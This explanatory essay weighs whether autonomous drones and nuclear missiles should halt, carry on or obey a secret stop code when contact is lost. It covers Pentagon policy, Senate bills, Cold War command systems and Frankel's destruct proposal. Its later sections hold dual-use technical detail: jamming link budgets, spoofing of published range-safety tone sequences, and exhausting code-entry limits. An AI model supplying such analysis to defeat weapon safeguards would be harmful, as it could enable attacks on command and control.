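The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Arms Control Association, so the deadline was 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also put the deadline in early September.

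The Pentagon does not appear to have published the revision by early December, three months after the deadline. The revision may be late, or finished but not public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 directive is the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can know whether the revision restores a rule for lost contact or changes the duty to provide for deactivation.

The memorandum gives only general hints about what the revision should contain. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as an operator being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who has lost contact with a weapon can do neither. The memorandum also requires robustness, meaning that a system maintains its performance even outside its intended operating conditions. For a jammed drone, controllability seems to favor stopping and robustness seems to favor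 carrying on, and the memorandum does not rank them. A separate clause tells agencies to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

In a letter, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned of incidents "deliberately triggered by foreign adversarial manipulation of hastily fielded systems". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called in late July for updated definitions instead of a complete rewrite.

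The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of the weapons the directive governs. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new headquarters for the military's scattered drone programs is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### The Senate's version of an off switch

Some senators want to put the ability to stop autonomous weapons into law, where the Pentagon could not remove it by revising a directive. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would require human operators to "retain a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show "unintended or illegal behavior". An attack that breaks a ceasefire might count as "illegal", depending on the terms of the truce, but the clause does not cover every order to call off a weapon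 that is working properly.

The word "retain" in the bill could be important, because an operator whose link is jammed has arguably not retained a means of intervening. That reading would push designers towards a weapon that stops by itself. But the bill does not specify this, and the Pentagon could argue that installing an off switch is enough.

The exemptions are wide, covering mines and several kinds of supervised defensive weapons. They can also cover a weapon that no human continuously monitors, if the defense secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, notifies the congressional defense committees, and receives no objection from them within 30 days. Such a weapon would be exempt from the requirement to keep a means of deactivation, despite the lack of continuous monitoring.

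The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted similar language in its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists requirements for methods of intervention or termination and for "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". Here "fail-safe" means handing control back to a person, which is possible only if that person can still reach the weapon. A weapon designed to stop when it loses contact would stop even if no one could reach it.

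The draft would also create a record of failures and near misses, and require the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. In July, the language was still a committee's recommendation, and it would bind the Pentagon only if it stayed in the final defense bill and that bill became law.

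### Does stopping on silence hand the enemy a cheap defense?

The main objection to stopping when contact is lost, which Oktenli considered, is that an enemy can create a sanctuary by jamming. One jammer might turn back a whole swarm and could do so again the next day. Defenders of stopping have several replies.

One reply comes from the 1958 procedure. A weapon does not have to stay in contact throughout its mission, because its owner can choose the point at which a lack of contact will stop it. The bombers needed the "go" word before they committed to the attack, but jamming around the target afterwards could not turn them back. A drone could also check for permission at the near end of the valley, close to friendly transmitters, and then proceed without contact. To stop it, the enemy would have to jam the link at the checkpoint, probably from further away. The owner would give up some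 control, because a ceasefire announced after the drone had passed the checkpoint might not reach it.

The 2012 directive offers another way to limit what an enemy gains by jamming. If a drone that loses contact may finish attacking the target its operator selected but may not choose a new one, jamming that starts after the selection will not save that target. Jamming would still protect every vehicle the operator has not yet selected, which would be all of them if the drone was sent to search for targets on its own.

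A jammer strong enough to cover a valley also reveals its own position, so the weapon's owner can attack it with artillery or with missiles that home on radio signals. Short pulses are harder to locate, as Oktenli observed, so this argument for stopping works best when the weapon needs a sustained signal before it resumes its attack.

Continuing to operate after contact is lost can also help the enemy, which might jam the stop order on the day of a ceasefire. The Gallego letter describes a related danger, that an adversary might provoke an incident to make allies restrict American access to their bases or airspace.

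The argument that a stopped weapon can try again is weaker than it first appears because it depends on the jamming ending. If jamming turns back each mission independently with probability *j*, an owner needs 1/(1 − *j*) attempts on average to get one mission through. That is about 1.4 attempts if *j* is 0.3 and 10 if it is 0.9. If the jamming always works, no mission gets through. Each false halt may do little harm, but a long series can lose a battle, and *F* in the earlier comparison has to include that loss. For nuclear bombers, *M* was so large that stopping could still be the better choice. An army that depends on drones to hold its front line under daily jamming has much less reason to accept the same rule.

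## The case for carrying on when contact is lost

People who want weapons to carry on after losing contact expect to lose it often. In war, contact is usually lost because of distance, terrain or jamming, and the loss only occasionally blocks a commander's order to stop. If weapons stop whenever they lose contact, the enemy also has a good reason to buy more jammers. Supporters of carrying on would rather accept that some orders to stop won't get through than send out weapons that an enemy can switch off.

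The United States goes further with its nuclear missiles. They have no halt channel after launch, so it could not stop them even if communications were working.

### Missiles without a destruct button

American missiles on test flights usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile strays off course. Strategic Air Command refused to fit the same device to missiles armed for war. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024), which argues that this decision is out of date, quotes the command's reasons from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. The command worried that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, who led it from 1957 to 1964, objected that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would create a "fail-disable potential", because agents who knew enough about it could "dud"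 the weapons. His wording seems to cover American traitors as well as Soviet transmitters, so he might not have trusted even an unbreakable code.

Ordinary faults threaten a missile force much less than a stolen code does. If each of 1,000 missiles has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, about 950 will work, and the number will almost always be between 930 and 970. Now suppose the missiles never break down but all obey one destruct code, which the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of stealing. The average is still 950, but there is a 5 per cent chance that no missile arrives. An enemy who has stolen the code also knows that it can destroy the missiles, so it has little reason to fear them.

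The refusal seems to have rested on the judgment of officers like Power. Frankel's *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) reports that searches of Air Force and contractor archives and conversations with program managers turned up no official study of the question. Frankel, a physicist, thought a destruct system could be made secure against an enemy.

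In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to disarm or destroy any of its own nuclear weapons launched by accident or without authorization. Without a destruct mechanism, it is hard to see how the United States could keep that promise. Its land-based missiles take about thirty minutes to reach Russia, and its submarine missiles take about half that. A president who discovered a mistaken launch during the flight could do little except warn Russia.

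### Orders that outlast the commander

An enemy who cannot stop missiles in flight may try to prevent their launch by killing the people who can order it or cutting those people off from the crews. Nuclear powers have prepared for this in different ways.

The United States relies heavily on spare links. Aircraft can take over the launch of Minuteman missiles if the crews on the ground are out of action. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* reports that this arrangement is far from automatic and includes several checks. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 military instruction that grades the radio link between the aircraft and the silos. A connection rate of 99 per cent is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96 per cent is unacceptable. The actual results are secret. The instruction's formula for the chance that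 a warhead reaches its target assumes that the crew has already received a valid order, so it leaves out the danger that an enemy blocks it.

Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters with orders for submarine captains to follow if they lose every communications link. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024) quotes a declassified file from the 1980s that sets out the steps. A crew had to open a sealed envelope if there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. That envelope contained the fleet commander's instructions on when to open a second one, which held the prime minister's orders.

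Current procedures are secret, but Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, explains that the process before a captain may open the letter is long and has many stages. A submarine on patrol avoids transmitting because a signal could reveal its position, so its captain would not normally radio home to ask what had happened. The captain needs no code from London to unlock the weapons, because they have no such locks. In peacetime, the missiles are at several days' notice to fire, which makes a hasty launch less likely if a transmitter breaks.

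The letters do not necessarily order an attack. In 2016, the Guardian reported that the options were said to include retaliating, going to Australia, joining the American command if it still existed, and using the captain's own judgment. *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence holds no documents that could confirm this list. According to Forces News, Denis Healey, a former defense secretary, told the BBC that he would have found it very difficult to agree to use a nuclear weapon. Gower, a retired rear admiral who once oversaw policy on these communications, argues that the letters deter an enemy whatever they contain, because the enemy can never rule out retaliation.

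The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for the same emergency. Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a wiki for radio hobbyists, if the system detected signs of a nuclear strike, it checked its links to the war room of the General Staff. If a link still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down, because officials who could order a counterattack were presumably alive. If no link worked, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

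Accounts differ on how much of this was automatic. Blair (2014) describes an apparatus that "automated retaliation", which suggests that no human decision was necessary. The West Hawaii Today article on Valery Yarynich, the Soviet colonel whose job was to perfect the system, calls it partially automatic. That account probably deserves more weight, and it fits the description of a crew in a bunker.

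In this account, Perimeter was fail-deadly even though people made the final decision, because they had permission to attack if the line went dead and there were signs of a nuclear strike, though not if the line went dead without such signs. Under the British system of letters, silence alone can lead a captain to open the first envelope, but whether an attack follows depends on what the prime minister wrote and perhaps on the captain's judgment. The British system is fail-deadly only if the letter orders or permits retaliation.

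The British file also describes an arrangement for bombers that was clearly fail-deadly. If nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and the head of RAF Strike Command could not reach anyone with political authority, he could order retaliation on his own responsibility. Bombers had to take off to survive an attack and could then fly only until their fuel ran out. Submarines could stay hidden and wait, so the government saw no need to give the fleet commander the same power. The case for giving permission in advance is stronger when a weapon cannot wait for orders, as with a small drone whose battery may last only minutes.

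These arrangements could also make leaders less hasty, because a leader who is confident that the force can retaliate later does not have to launch on a doubtful warning. But the Soviet Union does not seem to have relied on this benefit, since Blair notes that it also adopted launch on warning.

### Drones that lose their operators

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine have a pilot who steers by watching live video. The radio link tends to fail near the target, where the pilot needs it most. A radio signal's strength in open air falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the target is a vehicle 10 kilometres from the pilot, carrying a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. The drone receives the two signals at equal strength when it is halfway there. At 1 kilometre from the vehicle, the jammer's signal is 81 times stronger than the pilot's, and at 100 metres it is about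 9,800 times stronger. A hill or building may also block the drone's line of sight to the pilot as it dives.

Onboard guidance for the last stretch avoids this problem. The pilot flies the drone close enough to see the target, marks it on the video and hands over control. Software on the drone then looks for the same pattern in each new image and steers to keep it centred. From that point, the drone can complete its attack without radio contact.

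More ambitious systems would also choose the target. Swope, in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*, argues that the United States needs them because jamming will sometimes succeed, however good its radios become. He points out that remotely operated machines stop working when they lose contact, while soldiers cut off from their commanders can still fight. In 2024, when he was writing, Ukraine was developing drone swarms that could find and attack targets without contacting an operator. Swope gives no figures for losses to jamming or for hit rates with and without onboard guidance, so readers cannot tell from his article how large the advantage is.

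An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an army sends 1,000 drones on separate missions, and jamming breaks the link on 60 per cent of them. A drone that keeps its link hits its target 60 per cent of the time. A drone that loses its link hits 50 per cent of the time with onboard guidance and never without it. The army wants to call off 20 missions and carry out the other 980.

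Onboard guidance raises the number of wanted attacks that succeed from about 235 to about 529 out of 980, a gain of 294. But jamming blocks the stop order on 12 of the 20 missions that the owner wants to call off, and 6 of those drones hit their targets. The owner gets 49 extra wanted hits for each unwanted one, so carrying on is better unless an unwanted hit is more than 49 times as bad as losing a wanted one. This is the same threshold as in the earlier comparison for an owner who calls off one mission in fifty.

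Better guidance would not change this ratio, because it would raise the success rates of wanted and unwanted attacks by the same proportion. Heavier jamming would not change it either if it affected all missions alike, but an enemy that saved its jamming for the day of a ceasefire would make it much worse.

Drones that need no radio also give the army using them more reason to jam. Swope expects that Russia and China will jam as much of the radio spectrum as possible once they have autonomous weapons, because they will no longer need radio for fighting at close range. This jamming would also block their own stop orders.

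### A glass thread instead of a radio

Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through optical fibre. The thin glass fibre unwinds from a spool behind the drone and carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone as pulses of light. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot can watch the target until impact and can still turn the drone away at the last moment if someone orders a stop.

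Fibre and onboard guidance therefore both preserve the attack, but only fibre preserves the halt channel. The table compares the methods when the enemy completely jams the radio.

| Method of control | Can the drone attack? | Can a stop order reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio throughout | No | No |
| Radio, then onboard guidance | Yes, if the pilot has already marked a target | No |
| Onboard choice of target | Yes | No |
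| Optical fibre | Yes, while the thread is intact | Yes, while the thread is intact |

A drone with onboard guidance can also have a fibre-optic cable. The pilot could then stop the drone while the cable was intact, and the software could finish the attack if the cable broke. The designer would still need a rule for lost contact, but it would apply less often.

The thread limits the drone's range to the length of the spool, and it can snag on trees or break in a sharp turn. Twenty drones searching a valley would need twenty threads, which could tangle. An enemy can also capture the pilot, who can then no longer stop the drone.

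Separate threads hold up much better against jamming than separate radios, because an enemy usually has to break threads one at a time. Losing one drone's thread leaves the other drones under control, so the failures are closer to the independent faults that backup channels handle well.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned headquarters for the Pentagon's drone programs that a four-star officer will lead. Vincent reports that, according to a memo of 30 November, its mission is to integrate the services and industry to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and "deliver persistent combat power". The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

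Congress must authorize the command's creation, and the officials in charge plan to discuss its powers with lawmakers by the end of December. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

Neither the mission nor the deadlines in Vincent's report include a rule for lost contact, though the guidance that the officials were due to send to the armed forces by 4 December could contain one. Without one, Directive 3000.09 applies, and its 2023 text allows a jammed weapon to carry on within the limits its commander has set. The emphasis on persistent combat power seems to favor weapons that keep fighting when jammed, but a drone controlled by fibre-optic cable would also meet that aim at short range.

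Swope suggests building weapons with a human-controlled mode and a fully autonomous mode, and using the latter only when battlefield conditions call for it. This leaves open whether the drone or an operator changes the mode. If the drone switches automatically when it loses contact, an enemy can remove human control by turning on a jammer. If an operator has to switch it before it enters the jammed area, the enemy can't trigger the change, but the operator must decide without knowing what will happen later.

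### When the attack is a mistake

The main objection to carrying on without contact is that nobody can call back a mistaken attack. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the warning, judged it false. Allen and Levin argue that if he had followed his training and the Soviet Union had retaliated, his superiors would have discovered their mistake within minutes. By then, only a working halt channel could have stopped the missiles from reaching their targets.

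Defenders of carrying on answer that people should catch mistakes before launch. Two authorized people handle a British launch order at every stage, and two officers on the submarine check that it is genuine. Petrov's decision also shows that a person can catch an error in time, although a safeguard that depends on an officer departing from his training is not very reassuring. For a drone with onboard guidance, the pilot makes the equivalent check by looking at the target before handing over control. These checks can prevent an attack that is already a mistake at launch, but not one that becomes a mistake afterwards because a truce has begun or civilians have entered the area.

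Designers can also restrict a weapon to a narrow class of targets. One of Swope's examples is Bullfrog, an American system that identifies hostile drones and shoots them down. Because these drones carry nobody, a wrong choice will often destroy only a machine. A weapon that targets vehicles has less margin for error, and one that targets people has almost none. Such errors can kill civilians, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. Even a weapon that recognized its targets perfectly could keep attacking after a ceasefire had begun.

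Swope accepts that autonomous weapons will make mistakes, but replies that human soldiers make them too and that a machine does not kill out of revenge. That may be a good argument about how often each attacks the wrong target. However, soldiers who have lost radio contact can still learn of a truce from a messenger, or notice that the enemy has stopped shooting and is waving a white flag. A drone can respond to such signs only if it has been designed to recognize them.

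Short flight times are a better answer, at least for some drones. If a pilot hands over control 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, it will hit in about 17 seconds. In the example of 1,000 missions, suppose each flight lasts ten minutes, the 20 stop orders are spread evenly over the flights, and jamming begins only at the handover. On average, fewer than one of those orders would come after the handover, or about one in every 1,800 missions. A mistaken attack would then have to be about 1,800 times as bad as a lost one, instead of 49 times, to justify stopping when contact is lost.

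That reasoning works for a drone whose pilot has kept control until the last seconds, but not for the twenty drones that search a valley on their own for an hour, because their commander may learn of a ceasefire at any point during the search.

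## The case for a stop code that only the owner can use

A weapon with a secret stop code keeps operating, even if it receives no messages, until it receives the right code. Supporters accept that jamming will cause some missed halts. In return, they expect that the owner can stop the weapon whenever the link works and that an enemy without the code cannot cause a false halt. Nuclear missiles are the hardest test, because a false halt could leave a country unable to retaliate and a missed halt could start a nuclear war.

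American missiles have no such code, and the Air Force has had to rely on makeshift measures. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* recounts that on 10 January 1984, operators received a message that a Minuteman III with three nuclear warheads was starting its launch sequence by itself. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid, which was an established Air Force procedure. The cause was a computer glitch, and the officer in charge later denied that there had been any real risk.

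### What the 1971 agreement requires

Article 2 of the 1971 Accidents Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covers accidental, unauthorized and other unexplained incidents in which a nuclear weapon could explode. The country that owns the weapon must notify the other immediately and try to disarm or destroy the weapon "without its causing damage".

Frankel, the physicist who argued for postlaunch destruct in 1990, found no evidence that the two sides had later changed the wording. He noted that the American arms control agency's summary of the treaty left out the duty to disarm or destroy the weapon. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote in 1980 that the agreement required "every feasible effort" to prevent a nuclear war by accident. A government could answer that it has promised only to use whatever means it already has, and that the text does not oblige it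 to build a destruct device.

### From a stray launch to a destroyed warhead

Frankel's system starts by detecting the launch. Sensors near the silos could report it, as could the satellites that watched for the heat of Soviet rockets, since they could already see American ones. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for this, so each would carry a small transmitter to report its launch. The transmitter could delay its signal until the missile was far enough away not to reveal the launch site.

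The people who can order a launch would also decide whether to destroy the missile, because only they can say whether they authorized it. At any level of command that cannot decide on a launch, different staff would operate the launch and destruct systems. If the power to launch passed to a lower commander during a war, the power to destroy would pass with it.

The Earth's curvature would usually block a direct signal, so the control centre would send the order through satellites. Two or three geostationary satellites could cover most flight paths.

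Disarming the warhead would be the simplest and cheapest response, but the target country would still see it coming on radar and might retaliate. The explosives used in test flights could break up the missile while its engines were burning, but that phase lasts only about five minutes, which might be too short to detect a launch, judge it and send an order. Frankel therefore also wanted a way to destroy the warhead in space. Since an ordinary explosion there could be faked, he considered setting off the warhead itself at very low power, so that satellites could confirm its destruction from the X-rays. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an ocean, climb into radar view and transmit a beacon.

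### Guessing the code and stealing it

The destruct order is a random 32-bit number, and the missile destroys itself if it receives a number that matches its stored copy. There are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible numbers. If the receiver allows 100 tries, an enemy who guesses at random has a 100/2<sup>32</sup> chance of success, or about 2 in 100 million. If each of 1,000 missiles has its own number, an enemy with 100 guesses at each has about 1 chance in 43,000 of destroying at least one.

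Frankel preferred a random number to an encrypted phrase such as "destroy the weapon". An eavesdropper who collects encrypted phrases may eventually break the cipher and read later ones, but cannot predict a random number from earlier ones.

The limit on tries creates a weakness that Frankel does not discuss. An enemy who wants the missile to keep flying could send 100 wrong numbers and use up the tries before the real order arrives. Frankel would open the receiver only for short periods and change the times and frequencies, which makes this attack harder. A longer code makes the limit unnecessary. If the code had 128 bits and the receiver accepted a million guesses a second for half an hour, the enemy's chance of success would be about 5 in 10<sup>30</sup>.

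The owner also needs to change the codes regularly in case a spy has copied some. In Frankel's procedure, the missile generates a new code and disguises it with a key, another random number that the missile field and the control centre already share. The equipment compares the code and the key bit by bit, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. If the code is 011010 and the key is 110110, the field sends 010011. The centre compares 010011 with the key in the same way and recovers 011010. An eavesdropper who intercepts 010011 learns nothing about the code, because any six-bit code could have produced it with a suitable key. The disguise is secure only if each key is used once.

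Theft of the codes is a greater danger than guessing, and Frankel concedes that no general principle can reduce the risk of espionage to zero. He would limit the damage by storing the codes in several protected centres, each with the codes for only part of the force.

He also suggests splitting each code among several centres so that none has all of it. The centres could send their pieces through different transmitters for the missile to combine, and it might need only some of them, such as any three of five. Suppose a spy has a 5 per cent chance of copying the piece at each centre, and each centre has a 10 per cent chance of being cut off when the president needs it. If these events are independent, the spy has about a 0.1 per cent chance of obtaining the whole code, and the president has about a 0.9 per cent chance of being unable to assemble it. With the whole code at one centre, the figures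 would be 5 and 10 per cent. As with other *k*-of-*n* rules, much of this gain disappears if the failures have a common cause, such as one traitor with access to several centres.

The pieces should not be sections of the number. A thief who had 16 of the 32 bits would face only 65,536 possibilities, and would have about a 1 in 655 chance of finding the code in 100 tries. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979, in which any three pieces are enough to reconstruct the code but any two reveal nothing about it.

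### A code that switches off the destruct system

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was no risk. Splitting the codes cannot give that assurance, so Frankel added a "disable code".

The missile's destruct circuit is active in peacetime and during a crisis. Once leaders have irrevocably decided to attack, the control centre can send a code that disables the circuit, either before the launch order goes out or after the centre learns that a launch was legitimate. The missile then no longer responds to any destruct order, whether genuine or stolen, and no radio signal can reactivate the circuit. The centre does not send the code after a launch on warning, because the warning may turn out to be false.

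| Situation | Has the centre sent the disable code? | Can the owner destroy the missile in flight? | Can an enemy with the stolen destruct code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental or unauthorized launch | No | Yes | Yes |
| Launch on an unconfirmed warning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberate attack | Yes | No | No |

In the first case, an enemy that used the destruct code would be helping the owner. In the third, stealing the code no longer helps the enemy. Launch on warning remains vulnerable, because an enemy that really had attacked could use stolen codes to destroy the retaliation before the owner confirmed the attack.

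The disable code partly solves the problem that a jammed drone has no way to distinguish a day of battle from the day of a ceasefire. While the link still works, the owner signals to the missile that no genuine order to stop will follow. Jamming and forgery then have no effect during the rest of the flight.

In exchange, the owner's leaders lose the ability to call off an attack after launch. If they order a deliberate attack because of a false report, or the enemy surrenders ten minutes after the launch, they cannot destroy the missiles. The brigade commander with twenty drones over a valley would have the same problem for longer. Her drones would be safe from stolen stop codes for the whole hour, but she could not call them off when the ceasefire began.

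Leaders also have to choose when to send the disable code. If they send it by cable before launch, the enemy cannot jam it, but they lose the half-hour of flight in which they might discover a mistake. If they send it by radio during the flight, they keep some of that time, but an enemy with stolen destruct codes could jam the disable code and destroy the missiles.

An officer planning an unauthorized launch could steal the disable code and use it to make his missile unstoppable. This is one reason to keep the code with senior commanders even after the launch codes have passed to junior ones, as Frankel suggests. If someone did misuse the code, the missile would be no harder to stop than American missiles are now.

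### Launching first and deciding later

In a 1979 article on launching Minuteman missiles under attack, Richard Garwin, a physicist and government science adviser, had already discussed destroying them after launch. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Garwin thought launching under attack could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, condemned it in the Washington Post.

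Frankel cites Garwin's article and adds his own argument that an enemy may doubt a president would launch within the few minutes a warning allows. If the president could still destroy the missiles in flight, he argues, there would be about 20 more minutes to decide. That would make the threat to launch some of them on warning more believable, and so a better deterrent.

The Air Force had wanted the same freedom for its bombers in 1958, but a bomber that received no order turned back. One of Frankel's missiles would continue to its target if it received no order, so every destruct order would have to get through and work.

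Frankel acknowledged another objection, that a president might "play chicken" by launching missiles as a threat, intending to destroy them later. He thought the history of the previous 40 years made this unlikely. But even a cautious president could not count on the other side to wait. It would see hundreds of approaching missiles on radar and have only an American promise that they might not arrive.

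### Jamming a 12-watt satellite

Frankel calculated how powerful the satellite's transmitter would have to be. With *B* for the bandwidth, his formula for the ratio of signal to noise at the missile is:

*P*<sub>r</sub>/*P*<sub>n</sub> = *P*<sub>0</sub>*Gσ* / (4π*R*<sup>2</sup>*kTB*)

Here *P*<sub>0</sub> is the transmitter's power and *G* is the antenna's gain, the factor by which its dish concentrates that power towards the Earth. *R* is the distance, and *σ* is the area over which the missile's antenna collects the signal. The product *kTB* is thermal noise, the random electrical noise in any warm receiver, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature.

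He allowed ten minutes to send 50 different 32-bit codes six times each, a total of 9,600 bits. The satellite would transmit for only a tenth of those ten minutes, so it would need to send 160 bits a second. The signal would travel about 42,000 kilometres at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, at which a dish 40 centimetres across gives a gain of 158. A signal 10 times stronger than the noise is usually enough, but he required 100 times to allow for losses. The satellite would then need to transmit at 12 watts, about the power of a small LED lamp.

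This calculation leaves out jamming. Because the dish concentrates its power, the 12-watt transmitter is as strong in the missile's direction as 1,900 watts radiated equally in all directions. A jammer 2,000 kilometres from the missile is 21 times closer than the satellite, so it can match the signal with 441 (21<sup>2</sup>) times less power, or about 4 watts radiated towards the missile. With a 40-centimetre dish of its own, the jammer would need a transmitter of less than 0.03 watts. The missile's antenna makes jamming easier because Frankel designed it to receive from all directions, so it receives a jammer below as well as it receives a satellite above.

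Spread-spectrum transmission raises the power the jammer needs. The satellite replaces each bit with a long, fast sequence of pulses, called chips, in a secret pattern that is also stored in the missile. This spreads the signal across a much wider band. The missile's receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the same pattern and adds up the results to recover the bit. Jamming pulses sent without the pattern mostly cancel out in this sum.

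The advantage, called processing gain, is roughly the number of chips per bit. If the satellite sends 16 million chips a second to carry Frankel's 160 bits, the gain is 16,000,000/160, or 100,000. The jammer has to radiate about 430,000 watts towards the missile to match the signal. The satellite still needs 12 watts, because the receiver narrows the wanted signal again before comparing it with the noise.

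A large dish can cancel much of this advantage. At the same wavelength, a dish 10 metres across has a gain of roughly 60,000 after ordinary losses, so a transmitter of less than 10 watts could supply the 430,000 watts of effective power. Its beam would be only about 24 kilometres wide at that distance, so the jammer would have to follow each missile with a separate beam. That might be practical against one missile but much harder against hundreds. The satellite's owner could respond with a wider band, a stronger transmitter or satellites in lower orbits.

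It is therefore much easier to make a stop code hard to guess than to make it hard to jam. Each extra bit in the code halves an enemy's chance of guessing it and takes almost no extra resources. Doubling the power a jammer needs requires twice the bandwidth or twice the transmitter power, and the enemy can respond by doubling its own power. An enemy who steals the spreading pattern can also jam with it, which removes the gain from spreading completely.

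The weakness of the link may matter less for accidents than these figures suggest, because a country about to be hit by a stray missile may not want to jam the order to destroy the missile. The weakness matters more for a disable code sent during flight, because an enemy with stolen destruct codes would want to block it.

### How test ranges destroy their own missiles

Range safety officers already use coded signals to destroy vehicles in flight. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, one of them destroyed its two boosters, which were still flying. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) describes the destruct device on Minuteman test missiles. An explosive charge along the side of each stage splits it open, so it loses thrust and falls into the sea.

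The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets the American rules for such equipment. It covers an older kind of receiver that responds to audio tones and an "enhanced" kind that responds to digital messages. To destroy a vehicle with the older kind, the range first arms the system by sending tones A and C together, then replaces C with B. The receiver must ignore the combination of A and B unless A and C came first.

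This sequence protects against stray signals and faults, but the standard publishes it. An enemy who knew a vehicle's assigned frequency and tones could send the sequence. These receivers also tend to follow the strongest signal on their frequency, so a range that switches between transmitters must not leave a gap long enough for an outsider to capture the receiver. The standard requires a tone receiver to reject interference of less than 80 per cent of the wanted signal's power, which gives no assurance against a stronger transmitter.

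Honeywell's *EFTR80-1*, a product page for an enhanced receiver, advertises better security than older models because the receiver decrypts its commands with Triple DES. The American standards agency no longer approves that cipher for new encryption, but it is still far harder to imitate than a published pair of tones. Encryption protects against forged orders. To protect against weak reception, the standard requires the signal to be at least 12 decibels (about 16 times) stronger than the minimum for reliable operation, over 95 per cent of the directions around the vehicle. That margin may help against a weak jammer but not against a determined one.

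RCC 319 also has an optional rule for loss of signal. The range continuously transmits a monitor tone or message, and the vehicle destroys itself if its receiver does not detect it for a set time, which depends on the vehicle's performance. The standard calls this "fail-safe", and the name fits an uncrewed test vehicle because wreckage in an evacuated area is the least harmful outcome. In a bulletin about crewed flights, NASA (2023) instead calls flight termination systems "fail-destruct". An accidental activation could kill the crew before the escape system worked, so NASA requires protection against it even after two faults.

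Designers can connect two receivers so that the vehicle destroys itself only if both lose the signal. This 2-of-2 rule prevents one broken receiver from ending a test, but a jammer can block the signal to both at once. On some vehicles, the range can turn this loss-of-signal destruct on and off by radio during flight. The ordinary destruct order still works when it is off.

"Safing", which switches off the destruct system in flight, is a closer equivalent to Frankel's disable code. The standard allows automatic safing only when at least two conditions are met, such as a set flight time and an empty fuel tank, and only once the stage is in orbit or can no longer reach a populated area. The range thus gives up its power to destroy the vehicle after the danger has passed, whereas the owner of a nuclear missile would give up that power just before the missile did the most damage.

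The ranges' experience supports Frankel's claim that the parts are conventional, but the ranges have different priorities from a nuclear force. A false halt usually destroys a test vehicle, and the standard allows the vehicle's owner to accept that risk. A missed halt could kill people on the ground, so the destruct system must have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, with 95 per cent confidence.

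At a reliability of 0.999, the system would very probably destroy one stray missile, as long as the signal arrived. If the United States launched about 400 land-based missiles on a false alarm and then tried to destroy them all, the chance that at least one would survive is 1 − 0.999<sup>400</sup>, or about 33 per cent, assuming independent failures. A device reliable enough for a single accidental launch would therefore not make launch on warning safe.

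Some test vehicles carry a computer that can end the flight without a command link to the ground. It compares data from at least two independent tracking sources with preset limits and destroys the vehicle if it strays or breaks up. Such a computer would not stop a missile launched by mistake, because a missile flying accurately towards Moscow would stay within its limits.

### The proposal's return in 2024

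Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, revived the idea in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in September 2024. They propose a one-way link that would let the president abort a mission, and want the Pentagon to include it in the Sentinel program, which is to replace the Minuteman missiles. Technicians would load the codes immediately before launch, so an enemy who had seen the hardware design would still lack the codes.

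They also say a signal could reach the missile during the engines' five-minute burn and for most of the 20 to 25 minutes of unpowered flight. As the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, a layer of hot, electrically charged gas blocks radio signals, leaving at most a few seconds for contact before the explosion. Allen and Levin note that satellite navigation signals carry about 50 bits a second. At that rate, a 32-bit code would take 0.64 seconds and a 128-bit code about 2.6 seconds, with little time for repeats.

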